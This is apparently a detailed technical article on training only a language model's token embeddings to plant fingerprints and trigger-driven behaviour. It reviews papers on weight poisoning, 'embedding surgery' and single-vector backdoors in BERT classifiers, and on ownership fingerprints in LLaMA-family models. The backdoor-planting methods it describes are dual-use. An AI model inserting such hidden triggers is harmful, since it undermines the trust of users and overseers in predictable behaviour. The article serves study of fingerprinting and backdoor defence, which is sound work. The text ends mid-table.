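# Training only the token embeddings to plant behaviour in a language model

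## What does it mean to train only the token embeddings, and why do it?

A language model first replaces each piece of text (a token) with a vector called its embedding. These vectors are stored in a matrix called the embedding table, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. Embedding-only training is fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that changes rows of this table and no other weights. Developers use it to plant behaviour, such as giving a secret response that identifies a stolen copy of the model, or reliably answering in one sentence when given a new word. The technique came out of security research on hidden triggers.

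### One prompt, from text to prediction

LLaMA2 7B is an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. When it is given the prompt "Water boils at", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and gives each its number in the vocabulary. If there are three tokens, the model fetches three rows from its embedding table, one per number. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, write this step as h = Ex, where E is the table and x stands for the token. If x is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's number, the product is the vector stored for that token. This lookup doesn't depend on context, so "at" gets the same vector in every sentence.

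The three vectors, each 4,096 numbers long, then pass through 32 layers. The first half of each layer, attention, mixes information between positions, so the vector at "at" comes to depend on "water" and "boils". The second half, the feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, called the last hidden state, and multiplies it by another matrix, the output head. This gives one score for each of the 32,000 vocabulary items. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

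Training adds a backward pass. The trainer supplies the token that should come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Backpropagation then calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss. In embedding-only training, backpropagation still has to run through all 32 layers to reach the embedding table, but the optimiser changes only the embedding rows. Because the layers still compute the same function, the method can bring out only behaviour that they already produce for some choice of input vectors.

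### Which weights change

Freezing weights means keeping them fixed while others train. Full fine-tuning freezes nothing. A popular compromise is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. The layer then uses W₀ + BA, in the notation of *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025). For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in W₀. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights on GPT-3 than full fine-tuning needs. LoRA usually changes the computation inside the layers, whereas embedding-only training changes the token vectors they receive as input.

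*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's weights into the embedding table and the non-embedding weights, which include the attention, feed-forward and normalisation weights. Whether the output head is trained depends on the model. LLaMA2 has a separate output head, which stays frozen with the other non-embedding weights. Other models have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. Changing a token's row in a tied model therefore alters both how the model represents that token as input and how readily it produces the token as output.

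The embedding table is a small part of a large model. In the module listing for LLaMA2 in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072,000 weights. That is about 2% of the model's roughly 6.7 billion weights, and about twice the size of the four attention matrices in a single layer combined.

When the output head is separate, most of the table stays unchanged, because a row receives a training signal only if its token occurs in the training text. (Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all trainable weights slightly at each step, can still change the other rows.) A secret key of 60 tokens therefore trains 60 rows, or fewer if tokens repeat. Sixty rows hold 245,760 numbers, about one in 27,000 of the model's weights. With tied embeddings, every row contributes a score at every prediction, so even the rows of absent tokens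 receive a signal.

### Three versions of the method

Researchers have used embedding-only training in three versions that differ in how much they can disturb.

In one of their experiments, Xu and colleagues trained the whole embedding table, so every row could change. In LLaMA2 7B this makes 131 million weights trainable, though which of them change depends on the training text.

Existing-row training updates the embeddings of one or a few tokens already in the vocabulary and freezes every other weight, including the rest of the embedding table. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained only the row for a rare string such as "cf" in BERT, an older model for classifying text. This changed 768 of the model's about 110 million weights.

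New-row training adds a token to the vocabulary that no text has ever contained. The trainer gives the token's row in the embedding table a starting vector, often a copy of some neutral word's, and trains only that row. Hewitt and colleagues do this and also bar the model from producing the new token, so that it works only as input. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) train the new row on paragraphs that define a concept. They replace each mention of the concept's name with the new token and adjust the row until the frozen model predicts the paragraphs as well as it can.

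Training only new embedding rows also has uses unrelated to planting behaviour. A developer who extends a tokenizer to cover more languages needs embeddings for the added tokens, and *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) obtains them by training only the rows that the old and new vocabularies do not share. The largest run of this kind comes from Liquid AI. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) trained some 62,000 new rows of an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens of text. They froze the 63,151 rows carried over from the old vocabulary because these drifted harmfully when trained without the rest of the model. Training the new rows recovered 4.8 of the 5.8 benchmark points lost in the change of tokenizer, and recovering the rest required unfreezing the whole model. This shows that training embeddings alone can achieve a lot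 but has limits, though the result does not carry over directly to planting a ten-word secret, because their model has tied embeddings and their goal was general competence.

Standard software supports training selected rows of the embedding table. Hugging Face's *Trainable Tokens*, part of the company's PEFT library for fine-tuning with few trainable weights, takes a list of token numbers and trains only those rows. In preliminary benchmarks on gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with a large vocabulary, it used about 4 GiB less graphics memory than training the full table. The saving shrinks as the list of tokens grows. The tool does not create tokens, so users must first add any new token to the tokenizer and enlarge the table.

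### Why plant behaviour at all

The main commercial reason to train only the token embeddings is to prove ownership of a model. Training a large model is expensive. Training Meta's first LLaMA, for example, took 2,048 A100 processors 23 days. Publishers still release weights, often under licences that forbid commercial use or require credit. Someone can download such a model, fine-tune it on private data and present the result as their own work.

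Comparing weights directly does not reliably show whether one model descends from another. Xu and colleagues measured the average distance per layer between LLaMA2 7B and various other 7B models. Nous-Hermes, which was fine-tuned from LLaMA2, lay at a distance of 1.53, and Amber, an unrelated model with the same architecture, lay at 145. But Llemma, which also descends from LLaMA2, lay at 189, farther than Amber, so no threshold separates descendants from unrelated models. A suspect who offers the model only through an online interface also doesn't reveal the weights needed for the comparison.

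Publishers can instead plant a fingerprint before release. A fingerprint pair is a secret input, called the key, and the response that the publisher trains the model to give to it. If a suspect model gives the same response to the key, it probably descends from the published model. The key has to be something nobody would guess or type by chance. Xu and colleagues generated their keys with a short program that joins 8 to 15 fragments drawn from a list of classical Chinese phrases, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary tokens, shuffles the characters and appends the word "FINGERPRINT". Most of their experiments used ten such keys, all paired with the Japanese word for hedgehog.

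Their main measure is the fingerprint success rate, the share of keys that draw the planted response:

success rate = (number of keys xᵢ for which the model outputs y) / n

With ten keys, four correct responses make 40%. Before release, the rate shows whether the model learned the pairs at all. After someone else has trained the model further, it indicates persistence, or how much of the planted behaviour survives. A high rate is of little use if the model has become worse at everything else, so a fingerprint also needs harmlessness, meaning that ordinary performance, usually measured on standard benchmarks, should stay the same. Xu and colleagues add that planting should take little compute, that similar inputs should not trigger the response, and that a publisher should not be able to claim other people's models.

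The problem has since become harder. *iSeal* (2025) assumes a thief who controls both the weights and the software that runs them, and who can therefore tamper with the test. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) argues that a robust fingerprint should not depend on a few isolated pairs surviving, and spreads the evidence over many natural-looking questions. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that plant nothing and identify a model by its existing tendencies, such as biases in the supposedly random strings of ones and zeros it produces.

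The other constructive use is to control a model's behaviour. Some requests are hard to word so that a model follows them consistently, and a trained token can stand for them in a prompt. For example, the user can ask for "a ⟨new word⟩ answer" or tell the model not to generate whatever the token stands for. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) applies this idea to alignment training, using a trained token to limit the unwanted traits a model picks up from its fine-tuning data.

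### Where the method came from

Security researchers would describe a fingerprint as a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on clean text and gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears. It lists two usual measures, accuracy on clean text and the attack's success rate on text with the trigger. Harmlessness and fingerprint success clearly derive from these measures.

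Work leading to embedding-only training began with *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, in which Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested whether such triggers in weights downloaded from the internet could survive a user's own fine-tuning. In a step they called "embedding surgery", they replaced a rare word's embedding row with the average of the rows for ten words typical of the desired verdict, such as "great" for a favourable film review. Because rare words seldom occur in a user's training data, they expected later training to hardly change the row. They also trained the rest of the model. Yang and colleagues left the rest unchanged and used gradient descent to find the vector for one word, rescaling it to its original length at each step to make it less conspicuous. In *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the attack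 to mark ownership of a model. They trained the embeddings of a trigger, either a rare word or an odd phrase such as "green idea nose", against models for several tasks at once, then copied them into the model for release. Xu and colleagues moved from classifiers to models that generate text, and from short triggers to long scrambled keys. Hewitt and colleagues also froze the model and trained only vectors, but for new words that users are meant to know about and use.

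### The hope behind it

Xu and colleagues chose to train only the embedding table because full fine-tuning on nonsensical pairs had changed the weights drastically, and they suspected this caused the loss in ordinary performance. The idea was that changing less of the model should do less damage. Yang and colleagues had a stricter argument for training the embedding of a single rare word, which is that a prompt without that word never uses the altered row, so the change can't affect it.

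The strict argument does not extend to training the whole table. The tokenizer breaks a scrambled key into fragments that also occur elsewhere, and Xu and colleagues found such fragments in some, if not all, of the ordinary datasets they used for later fine-tuning. Changing a fragment's row to fit the key therefore also changes the input to the model when the same fragment appears in an ordinary Chinese or Japanese sentence. The 2% figure is not very reassuring either, because every prompt enters the model through the table and the frozen layers cannot adjust to what arrives. Whether changing fewer weights causes less collateral change therefore needs to be tested, and the answer may well differ between one rare row, a new row and the whole table.

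## How much of the model's behaviour stays the same?

If a model has a separate output head, editing a few embedding rows leaves its output exactly the same on text that contains none of the edited tokens. If the embeddings are tied, the edit also changes the output head, so the output can change on any text. The output can also change once the model generates an edited token, because that token becomes part of its input.

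### The locality argument

Suppose a developer trains only the embedding rows for a set of tokens S and freezes everything else, including a separate output head. For any text that contains no tokens from S, the model computes exactly the same hidden states, scores and probabilities as before. It uses the embedding table only to look up the rows for the tokens in the text, and training did not change those rows. The layers therefore receive the same vectors as before, and the layers and output head are themselves unchanged.

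This equality is exact whatever values the edited rows hold, even random numbers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, present it as an advantage of teaching a model new words, because a user who leaves the new word out of a prompt gets the original model. They contrast this with soft prompting, which places trained vectors in front of every input.

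In a model that generates text, the computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. The guarantee therefore also covers the part of a text before the first edited token.

The condition applies to tokens, not words, so a sentence may look unrelated to a secret key and still share a token with it. Many models also place a special marker at the start of every input. If the training examples include that marker and the developer has not frozen its embedding row, every prompt contains an edited token, so the guarantee covers none of them.

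Edited tokens can also enter the text during generation, because the model reads back each token it produces. The original and edited models behave identically until one of them produces an edited token. From the next step on, the edited model looks up a changed embedding for that token, and the two can diverge. If an edited token has a probability of 0.001 at every step, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing it at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The chance is normally much lower for a string like "cf". For a newly added token, a developer can reduce the chance to zero by preventing the model from producing it, as Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did.

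### Which rows training moves

With separate input and output matrices, an input row gets no gradient if its token is absent from the training data. Land and Bartolo (2024) used this fact in *Fishing for Magikarp* to search for tokens that a model had hardly seen in training. The input rows of such tokens stay near their small starting values or, under weight decay, shrink towards zero. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, the length of a token's input row correlated strongly with how often the token appeared in the data.

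Weight decay alone is enough to change the model's output, though the effect on behaviour is probably slight. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, the common optimiser AdamW multiplies each trainable row by 0.99999 at every step. After 1,000 steps, the row of a token that never appears in the training data is about 1% shorter. Freezing the rows that aren't meant to change avoids the problem. Applying LoRA to the embedding table is less selective than training chosen rows, and Hugging Face warns that it may also change tokens the user wanted to leave alone.

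Developers often mix ordinary text into fine-tuning data as regularisation, to keep the model's general behaviour close to what it was. If the whole embedding table is trainable, this removes the guarantee that ordinary prompts give exactly the same results as before. Ordinary text contains "the", "of" and the comma, so their rows receive gradients and change, and almost every prompt uses them. The mixture may still keep general behaviour close to the original, but the developer has to measure how close.

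If only one token's embedding row is trainable and the output head is separate, training on ordinary text without that token has no effect, because the text produces no gradient for the row. Ordinary sentences help only if someone inserts the token into them, for example to teach the model when not to give the planted response.

The safest embedding rows to edit belong to tokens that almost never appear in ordinary text. Land and Bartolo tested 639 suspicious tokens in LLaMA2 7B and confirmed that 20 were under-trained, including "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files".

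### What changes when embeddings are tied

With tied embeddings, the model also multiplies a token's row e by the last hidden state h to get the token's score, e · h. If training changes the row to e + d, the score becomes

(e + d) · h = e · h + d · h.

The extra term d · h appears at every prediction on every input, whether or not the text contains the token.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 and the edit raises its score by 2. The softmax exponentiates scores, so the token's weight grows by a factor of e² (about 7.39), from 0.001 to 0.00739. The other tokens still have a combined weight of 0.999, so the new total is 1.00639. Dividing by this total gives the edited token a probability of about 0.0073 and lowers every other probability by about 0.6%, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.497.

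If this shift applied throughout a 500-token answer, it would raise the chance of the edited token appearing at least once from 39% to more than 97%, even though it looks negligible for a single prediction. Once the token appeared, its changed embedding row would become part of the model's input.

The size of the shift depends on direction as well as distance. If d is perpendicular to the hidden states, the scores do not change. Land and Bartolo describe a roughly constant component shared by hidden states, which lets a model give very low scores to tokens that are never the right answer. An edit along that component would consistently raise or lower the token's score on nearly every input. Editing an unused token's row in a tied model could therefore make the model start producing that token.

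In a tied model, the row of a token that is absent from the text still receives a gradient, equal to the token's probability times the final hidden state h. The optimiser moves the row in the opposite direction, which lowers the token's score. Ordinary text is therefore useful as regularisation even if only one row is trainable, because it makes the model less likely to produce the edited token where it doesn't belong.

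There is some evidence that a tied row serves mainly as an output vector. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained a tied model with one billion weights and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient signal on the shared table over the first 1,000 steps. They also found that, after a linear alignment, the table of a released tied model had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the output head of an untied counterpart and 0.53 to its input table. Press and Wolf had found the same tendency in older networks in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2017). These results concern pretraining, and the balance may differ when someone fine-tunes a single row, but they make it risky to treat a tied row as only an input vector.

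A developer can restore the guarantee by keeping the edited row out of the output calculation. If the token is new, the developer only needs to exclude it from the softmax, which then runs over the original vocabulary. This matters for the claim by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who tested their method on a Gemma model with tied embeddings. If the softmax had included their new row, it would have taken some probability from the other tokens even when the prompt did not contain the new word. Excluding an existing token would also prevent the model from producing it in legitimate uses, so the developer can instead save the original table as a separate output head, which requires storing a second matrix.

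### Which open models tie their embeddings

Small open models often tie their embeddings, because a separate output matrix would take up a large share of their weights. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 among the smaller models that do this. Larger models usually keep the two matrices separate. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie them, while those with 8 billion or more don't. Newer Qwen models appear to follow the same pattern. Qwen lists the output head of Qwen3.5 4B as tied to the token embedding, but its description of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 doesn't mention tying. NVIDIA's configuration for DeepSeek V4 has separate matrices by default, and OLMo 3 keeps them separate at every size.

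Google's Gemma 4 is an exception to the rule about size. Meta's documentation for its fairseq2 library lists tied embeddings for Gemma 4 models up to 31 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's software supports the family only in tied form. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.41 billion embedding weights for the 31-billion-parameter model, so untying the embeddings would make the model almost 5% larger.

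Gemma 4 also passes its final scores through a soft cap of 30, a smooth function that compresses large values, so the shift is no longer exactly d · h. With the usual form of the cap, 30 × tanh(score/30), an edit that raises a raw score from 15 to 17 raises the capped score by about 1.5. The side effect is smaller but still occurs on every input.

### One changed vector in a text classifier

Yang and colleagues provided the early experimental evidence for locality with their attack on BERT classifiers, which are an unusually favourable case. A classifier scores a few labels instead of the whole vocabulary, so the embedding table isn't used to score the output. It also stops after giving its label, so its output never becomes input.

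The experiments changed the vector of one rare string and measured trigger success, the share of texts with other labels to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label when the string is present. They also compared the model's accuracy on clean text with its accuracy after the usual attack, which trains all the weights. The results below are for attacks that used the target task's own training data. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, and Amazon contains product reviews. In QNLI the model judges whether a passage answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing.

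| Dataset | Trigger success, one vector changed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, one vector changed | Clean accuracy, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 92.55% | 92.55% | 91.51% |
| IMDb | 99.24% | 93.58% | 93.57% | 88.56% |
| Amazon | 100% | 97.03% | 97.00% | 96.42% |
| QNLI | 100% | 91.56% | 91.56% | 90.08% |
| QQP | 100% | 91.41% | 91.38% | 89.96% |

The two methods differed more when the attacker had no task data and used general Wikipedia text instead. Changing one vector still made the trigger work at least 98.6% of the time on all five datasets, with the same clean accuracy as in the table. Training all the weights reduced accuracy to 50% on IMDb, no better than guessing, and to 43% on QQP. On SST-5, which has five labels, Yang and colleagues planted a different trigger for each label. Nearly all the triggers worked every time, and accuracy stayed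 at 54.59%.

When a vector trained on the short sentences of SST-2 was used on the longer Amazon reviews, the attack succeeded on only 73% of them. Clean accuracy was still 97.00%, as the locality argument predicts, because other text is protected whether or not the planted behaviour works.

The argument also implies no loss of accuracy on text without the trigger, but accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.03 points on three datasets. On Amazon's 400,000 test reviews, 0.03 points is about 120 reviews. The most likely explanation is that a few test texts contained the trigger by chance. The candidate triggers included "mb", which a reviewer of a memory card might well write.

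Because such an edit hardly shows in ordinary tests, Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word in the vocabulary into a few clean sentences and checking whether the model then gives them all the same label. This is practical for a classifier with a few labels and one-word triggers, but much harder for a text generator whose trigger is a long sequence.

### Few weights, short distances and small effects

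The number of weights changed, the distance they move and the resulting change in behaviour do not determine one another. Yang and colleagues changed a single vector and gained almost complete control over the model's output on any text containing the trigger. Rescaling the vector to its original length did not guarantee that it stayed close to its starting point, since a vector of the same length can point in the opposite direction. In a model with separate input and output embedding matrices, an unused token's input row can move any distance without changing the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

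Embedding-only training can involve a large share of a model's weights. The smallest Gemma 4 model has extra embedding tables that supply each layer with its own token vectors. According to Google DeepMind's figures, embedding tables hold 2.74 billion of the model's 4.61 billion weights (59%), excluding the parts that process images and sound. In the 31-billion-parameter model, the share is under 5%.

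Behaviour has to be measured directly, and the result depends on the test. In the worked example, a token with a probability of 0.5 remained the most likely after the edit, so a multiple-choice benchmark would probably show no change, but a user reading long answers might notice the edited token in almost all of them.

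## What happened when fingerprints were trained into the embedding table alone?

In the main test of embedding-only training, Xu and colleagues found that it taught models fewer fingerprints than full fine-tuning and harmed their ordinary performance more. They later found a much better recipe for full fine-tuning but did not test embedding-only training with it on the same scale. Some of the poor results may therefore be due to the first recipe rather than to training only the embeddings.

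### The experiment

Ten of the 11 models were decoder-only, meaning they treat the prompt and the answer as one sequence and predict each token from those before it. They were LLaMA and LLaMA2 (7B and 13B each), Mistral 7B, Amber 7B, Vicuna 7B, RedPajama 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B. The eleventh, Google's mT5 11B, is an encoder-decoder model, in which one half processes the whole input and the other generates the answer. Most of the 11 were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because publishers often release these and leave the fine-tuning to users.

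Xu and colleagues trained the model on the ten scrambled keys, all paired with the same hedgehog response, and 50 ordinary examples from Flan, a public collection of instructions and answers. The ordinary examples were meant to stop the model from collapsing into nonsense. The team chose five per key for convenience and notes that another ratio might work better. Planting the fingerprint in LLaMA2 13B took less than a minute on one A100 processor.

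They planted the pairs in each model by full fine-tuning and, separately, by training only the embedding table. Either way, the released model responds to the key without extra parts, so the publisher can test a suspect model through an ordinary online interface.

They then trained the fingerprinted models further, as a user might. They fine-tuned every model except Vicuna separately on five instruction datasets: Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, with 52,000 examples each, and ShareGPT, NI v2 and Dolly 2, with 15,000 each. They fine-tuned Vicuna on 73,000 ShareGPT conversations instead. This gave 51 user models for each planting method. Fine-tuning could change all the weights and made three passes over the data, so each model was trained on between 45,000 and 219,000 examples after the 60 that planted the fingerprint.

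Xu and colleagues measured the fingerprint success rate before release and again after the users' training. In both cases, the model chose its most probable token at each step. They measured harmlessness with SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They gave the models no worked examples and averaged the scores of the ten decoder-only models.

### Results with the first recipe

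Before release, the models with embedding-only training had memorised the fewest keys. Full fine-tuning taught the keys better but severely lowered SuperGLUE scores, and embedding-only training lowered them even more. Xu and colleagues, who headed their discussion "Updating embedding only is far from enough," had hoped for the opposite when they restricted training to a small part of the model.

After the users' training, the two methods were about equally poor:

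| Model | Success rate, full fine-tuning | Success rate, embedding-only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 44% | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B | 40% | 46% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 44% | 46% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 44% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 40% |
| Amber 7B | 40% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 40% | 46% |
| RedPajama 7B | 40% | 44% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 42% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 40% | 42% |
| mT5 11B | 78% | 76% |

Embedding-only training did better than full fine-tuning on seven of the ten decoder-only models, averaging 43.2% against 40.6%. For most models, each figure pools ten keys over five user models, or 50 attempts, so the difference is little more than one attempt in 50. That is too small to show that more fingerprints survive with embedding-only training. But the models trained this way had learned fewer keys initially, so on average they must have lost a smaller share of what they had learned. Xu and colleagues suspect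 that the large weight changes in full fine-tuning made its fingerprints easier to erase.

A success rate of 40% can still be evidence of ownership. None of the 11 models gave the hedgehog response to any key before fingerprinting, so a suspect model that gives it to four keys out of ten is hard to explain as a coincidence. But the averages don't show how the successes were spread. An average of 40% could mean that four keys survived every dataset, which would be useful to a publisher, or that all ten survived two datasets and none survived the other three. Xu and colleagues required all ten keys to work before claiming ownership, and both methods failed by that standard.

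The length of the trigger made a large difference. Xu and colleagues also tried triggers from earlier work on classifiers. With full fine-tuning, the rare string "cf" had a success rate of 0% on all ten decoder-only models after the users' training. "Green idea nose", which Gu and colleagues had used, averaged 23% with full fine-tuning and 25% with embedding-only training. The single word "FINGERPRINT", without a scrambled secret, averaged 37% with full fine-tuning and 33% with embedding-only training.

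Adding the secret therefore raised the average by about 3 points for full fine-tuning and 10 for embedding-only training. Xu and colleagues had suspected that triggers of a few tokens are too short for the model to learn a reliable association. Long keys also give embedding-only training more rows to adjust, one for each additional distinct token, which should help it further.

The failure of "cf" contrasts sharply with the attack by Yang and colleagues, which controlled a classifier almost completely by changing the vector for one rare string. The two tests differ in several ways, including users' later training. Still, pushing a classifier towards one of two labels is much easier than making a text generator write a particular foreign word.

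### The explanation: too much pressure on one layer

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor memorisation to the small number of trainable weights, which limits what the model can learn. They attribute the harm to what they call training pressure. Full fine-tuning can spread the changes that link the keys to the response across all the layers. If only the embedding table is trained, every change has to be made there, so its rows may move far from their original values. The frozen layers then receive unfamiliar vectors, even for ordinary prompts.

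This account is reasonable, but Xu and colleagues measured only the outcomes, and they write that the larger shift is "possibly" the cause. They published weight distances between LLaMA2 and other public models, but not how far the embedding table moved in their own fingerprinted models. The account also fits a little awkwardly with their reason for trying the method. They had blamed the harm from full fine-tuning on a drastic change to all the weights, but embedding-only training also did harm, which they attributed to a drastic change in a few weights. Both explanations could be true, but checking them would require the distances, and preferably a run that kept the table close to its starting point to see whether the SuperGLUE scores recovered.

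A high learning rate could produce the same pattern. Most developers train language models with optimisers from the Adam family, where the learning rate largely determines how far a weight moves at each step, even if its gradient is small. A high rate could therefore move the embedding rows too far whether or not the keys were hard to learn, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

Which rows changed also matters, because the Flan examples and the scrambled keys both contain tokens that ordinary prompts use. Freezing the rows for common tokens would have shown whether changing them caused the damage, but the experiment left the whole table trainable.

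### Changing the recipe

Xu and colleagues then ran a smaller set of experiments on LLaMA2 7B to find a better recipe. They measured harm only on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short description.

The first change was to the loss. In the main experiment, they had trained the model to predict the whole example, including the scrambled key. For a key x with tokens x₁ to xₙ and a response y, this means raising the probability

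p(x, y) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) · p(y | x).

Only the last factor matters for the fingerprint, because the publisher supplies the key and needs only the response. All the others ask the model to predict random characters. If the key has 60 tokens and the response has six, 60 of the 66 predictions that contribute to the loss are about the key. (In the caption to their example key, Xu and colleagues write that only the response counted. Their account of the follow-up contradicts this, and the comparison there makes sense only if the main experiment scored everything.)

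Scoring only the response, p(y | x), consistently reduced the harm. It also made the fingerprint last longer. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the first few tokens of a key appear in users' data more often than the whole key does, so later training is more likely to overwrite what the model learned about how a key begins than a response that depends on the whole key.

The second change put the key in a natural setting. In the dialogue template, a system message describes a helpful assistant, the user asks it to decrypt the scrambled message and adds a hint that this is a fingerprint, and the assistant's answer introduces the hedgehog word in a short English phrase. Training often started with a loss above 3 with the bare template, but around 1 with the dialogue template. If this is the usual average per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 5% to 37%.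 Xu and colleagues found that the dialogue template improved both harmlessness and persistence, and they argue that forcing a model to learn text to which it assigns very low probability damages its other abilities.

Predictable English words lower the average loss wherever they are counted in it, so the lower starting loss does not prove that the secret itself became easier to learn. Xu and colleagues also replaced the Flan examples with ones from another instruction dataset to match the dialogue format, so some of the improvement may have come from the new ordinary examples and not from the template.

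Planting the fingerprint with LoRA reduced HellaSwag scores less than either full fine-tuning or embedding-only training, but later training erased the fingerprint more easily. *EverTracer* (2025), which proposes a rival fingerprint, reports that the success rate of this fingerprint, planted with LoRA and the dialogue template, fell to 0% on LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 after further fine-tuning. The paper names LoRA as a possible reason. Like embedding-only training, LoRA usually trains only a small share of the weights. Its milder effect on HellaSwag suggests that training few weights does not by itself cause the harm, and that the location of those weights in the model matters.

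The best combination was full fine-tuning with the dialogue template and a loss on the response alone. (The bare template appears here in the main text of the published version, apparently by mistake, since the appendix and the reported results support the dialogue template.) Xu and colleagues tested this combination on LLaMA2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Amber 7B, with three user datasets for each. After the users' training, the success rate was 100% in 11 of the 12 cases and 75% for Amber trained on Alpaca-GPT4. A rate of 75% is impossible with ten keys, but the reported figures fit a test with eight. When the models chose their words partly at random, as they do in many online services, the average success rate was between 87.5% and 100%.

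The harm to ordinary performance also disappeared. Across about two dozen tasks without worked examples, the average score of LLaMA2 7B rose from 52.73 to 53.40, while that of LLaMA2 13B barely changed, from 55.05 to 55.07. Xu and colleagues think the ordinary examples may have made the models slightly better at following instructions. To check whether the models revealed the secret response, they had each of the four write 2,000 passages from an empty prompt. The hedgehog word appeared in only one passage, in which LLaMA2 7B explained what the word means.

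The new recipe's one clear weakness was that models sometimes gave the secret response to keys that only resembled the real ones. After training on Dolly, LLaMA2 7B did so for 19.6% of these similar keys and LLaMA2 13B for 35.7%. Ordinary instructions never triggered the fingerprint, but someone who knew roughly what the keys looked like would have a fair chance of triggering it without the exact key.

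### How much of the failure came from the recipe?

Full fine-tuning did much better with a different recipe. On LLaMA2 7B, the success rate after users' training rose from an average of 44% over five datasets to 100% on each of three. The low figures in the main experiment are therefore not the best that full fine-tuning can achieve, and they may not be the best that embedding-only training can achieve either.

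The original loss probably made embedding-only training especially difficult. With the layers and the output head frozen, the model can learn the order of characters in a scrambled key only through changes to the preceding characters' vectors. The same characters recur in different orders across the ten keys, so a single vector has to help predict different continuations in different places. Most of the loss trained the table on this difficult task, which has no value for the fingerprint.

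The mT5 result also fits the idea that computing the loss on the keys held embedding-only training back. An encoder-decoder model normally takes the prompt into its encoder and computes the loss only on the answer. If Xu and colleagues trained mT5 in this standard way, it had the improved loss from the start. Its success rate with embedding-only training was 76%, far above the 40% to 48% of the decoder-only models and almost equal to its own 78% with full fine-tuning. But this is only one model, and it differs in other ways, such as its multilingual training and much larger vocabulary.

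But the recipe probably doesn't explain everything. In the main experiment, embedding-only training and full fine-tuning used the same data and loss, yet full fine-tuning taught the models more keys before release. A small added adapter reached 100% after the users' training with the same recipe, though under an easier test of ownership. In the follow-up on LLaMA2 7B, which also included embedding-only runs, full fine-tuning gave the best result.

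After that, researchers left embedding-only training out of their comparisons. The project page by Xu and colleagues presents only full fine-tuning and the adapter, and later researchers who used the fingerprint as a baseline made similar choices. *Fingerprint Vector* (2024) describes embedding-only training as a lightweight option but uses full fine-tuning with the dialogue template in its experiments. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses LoRA for 400 steps of eight examples each over 25 passes, or about 128 examples per pass. That is roughly twice as many as in the original, and they include lookalike keys that the model should learn to ignore. Neither paper tests whether embedding-only training would have done better with the improved recipe.

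## Why is it hard to store arbitrary pairs when everything else is frozen?

Embedding-only training works well when the frozen layers can already perform the desired computation, because the trained vectors only have to trigger it. It works much less well for arbitrary pairs, which follow no rule, so the vectors have to store every answer themselves in a form the layers can use. But ten fingerprint keys contain so little information that limited capacity is unlikely to explain why the model learned them so poorly.

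### Tasks that follow a rule

A token that makes a model answer in one sentence needs to store very little, because the model can already write short answers. But if the model has to learn a list that assigns a random number to every pair of words, the embeddings have to store the whole list, because the frozen layers don't contain it and learning half of it doesn't help with the other half.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tried both kinds of task on small transformers whose layers had random weights and stayed frozen. They trained only the token embeddings, a second table of vectors that mark each position in the text, and a separate output head. That is still more than a fingerprinter trains in LLaMA2.

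Four of the tasks followed a rule. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In retrieval, it reads up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then gives the value that followed one of them. In decimal addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers. In the last task, it decides whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The models had two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The table gives their median accuracy on test problems over ten runs.

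| Task | Embeddings and output head trained | Only embeddings trained | Only output head trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
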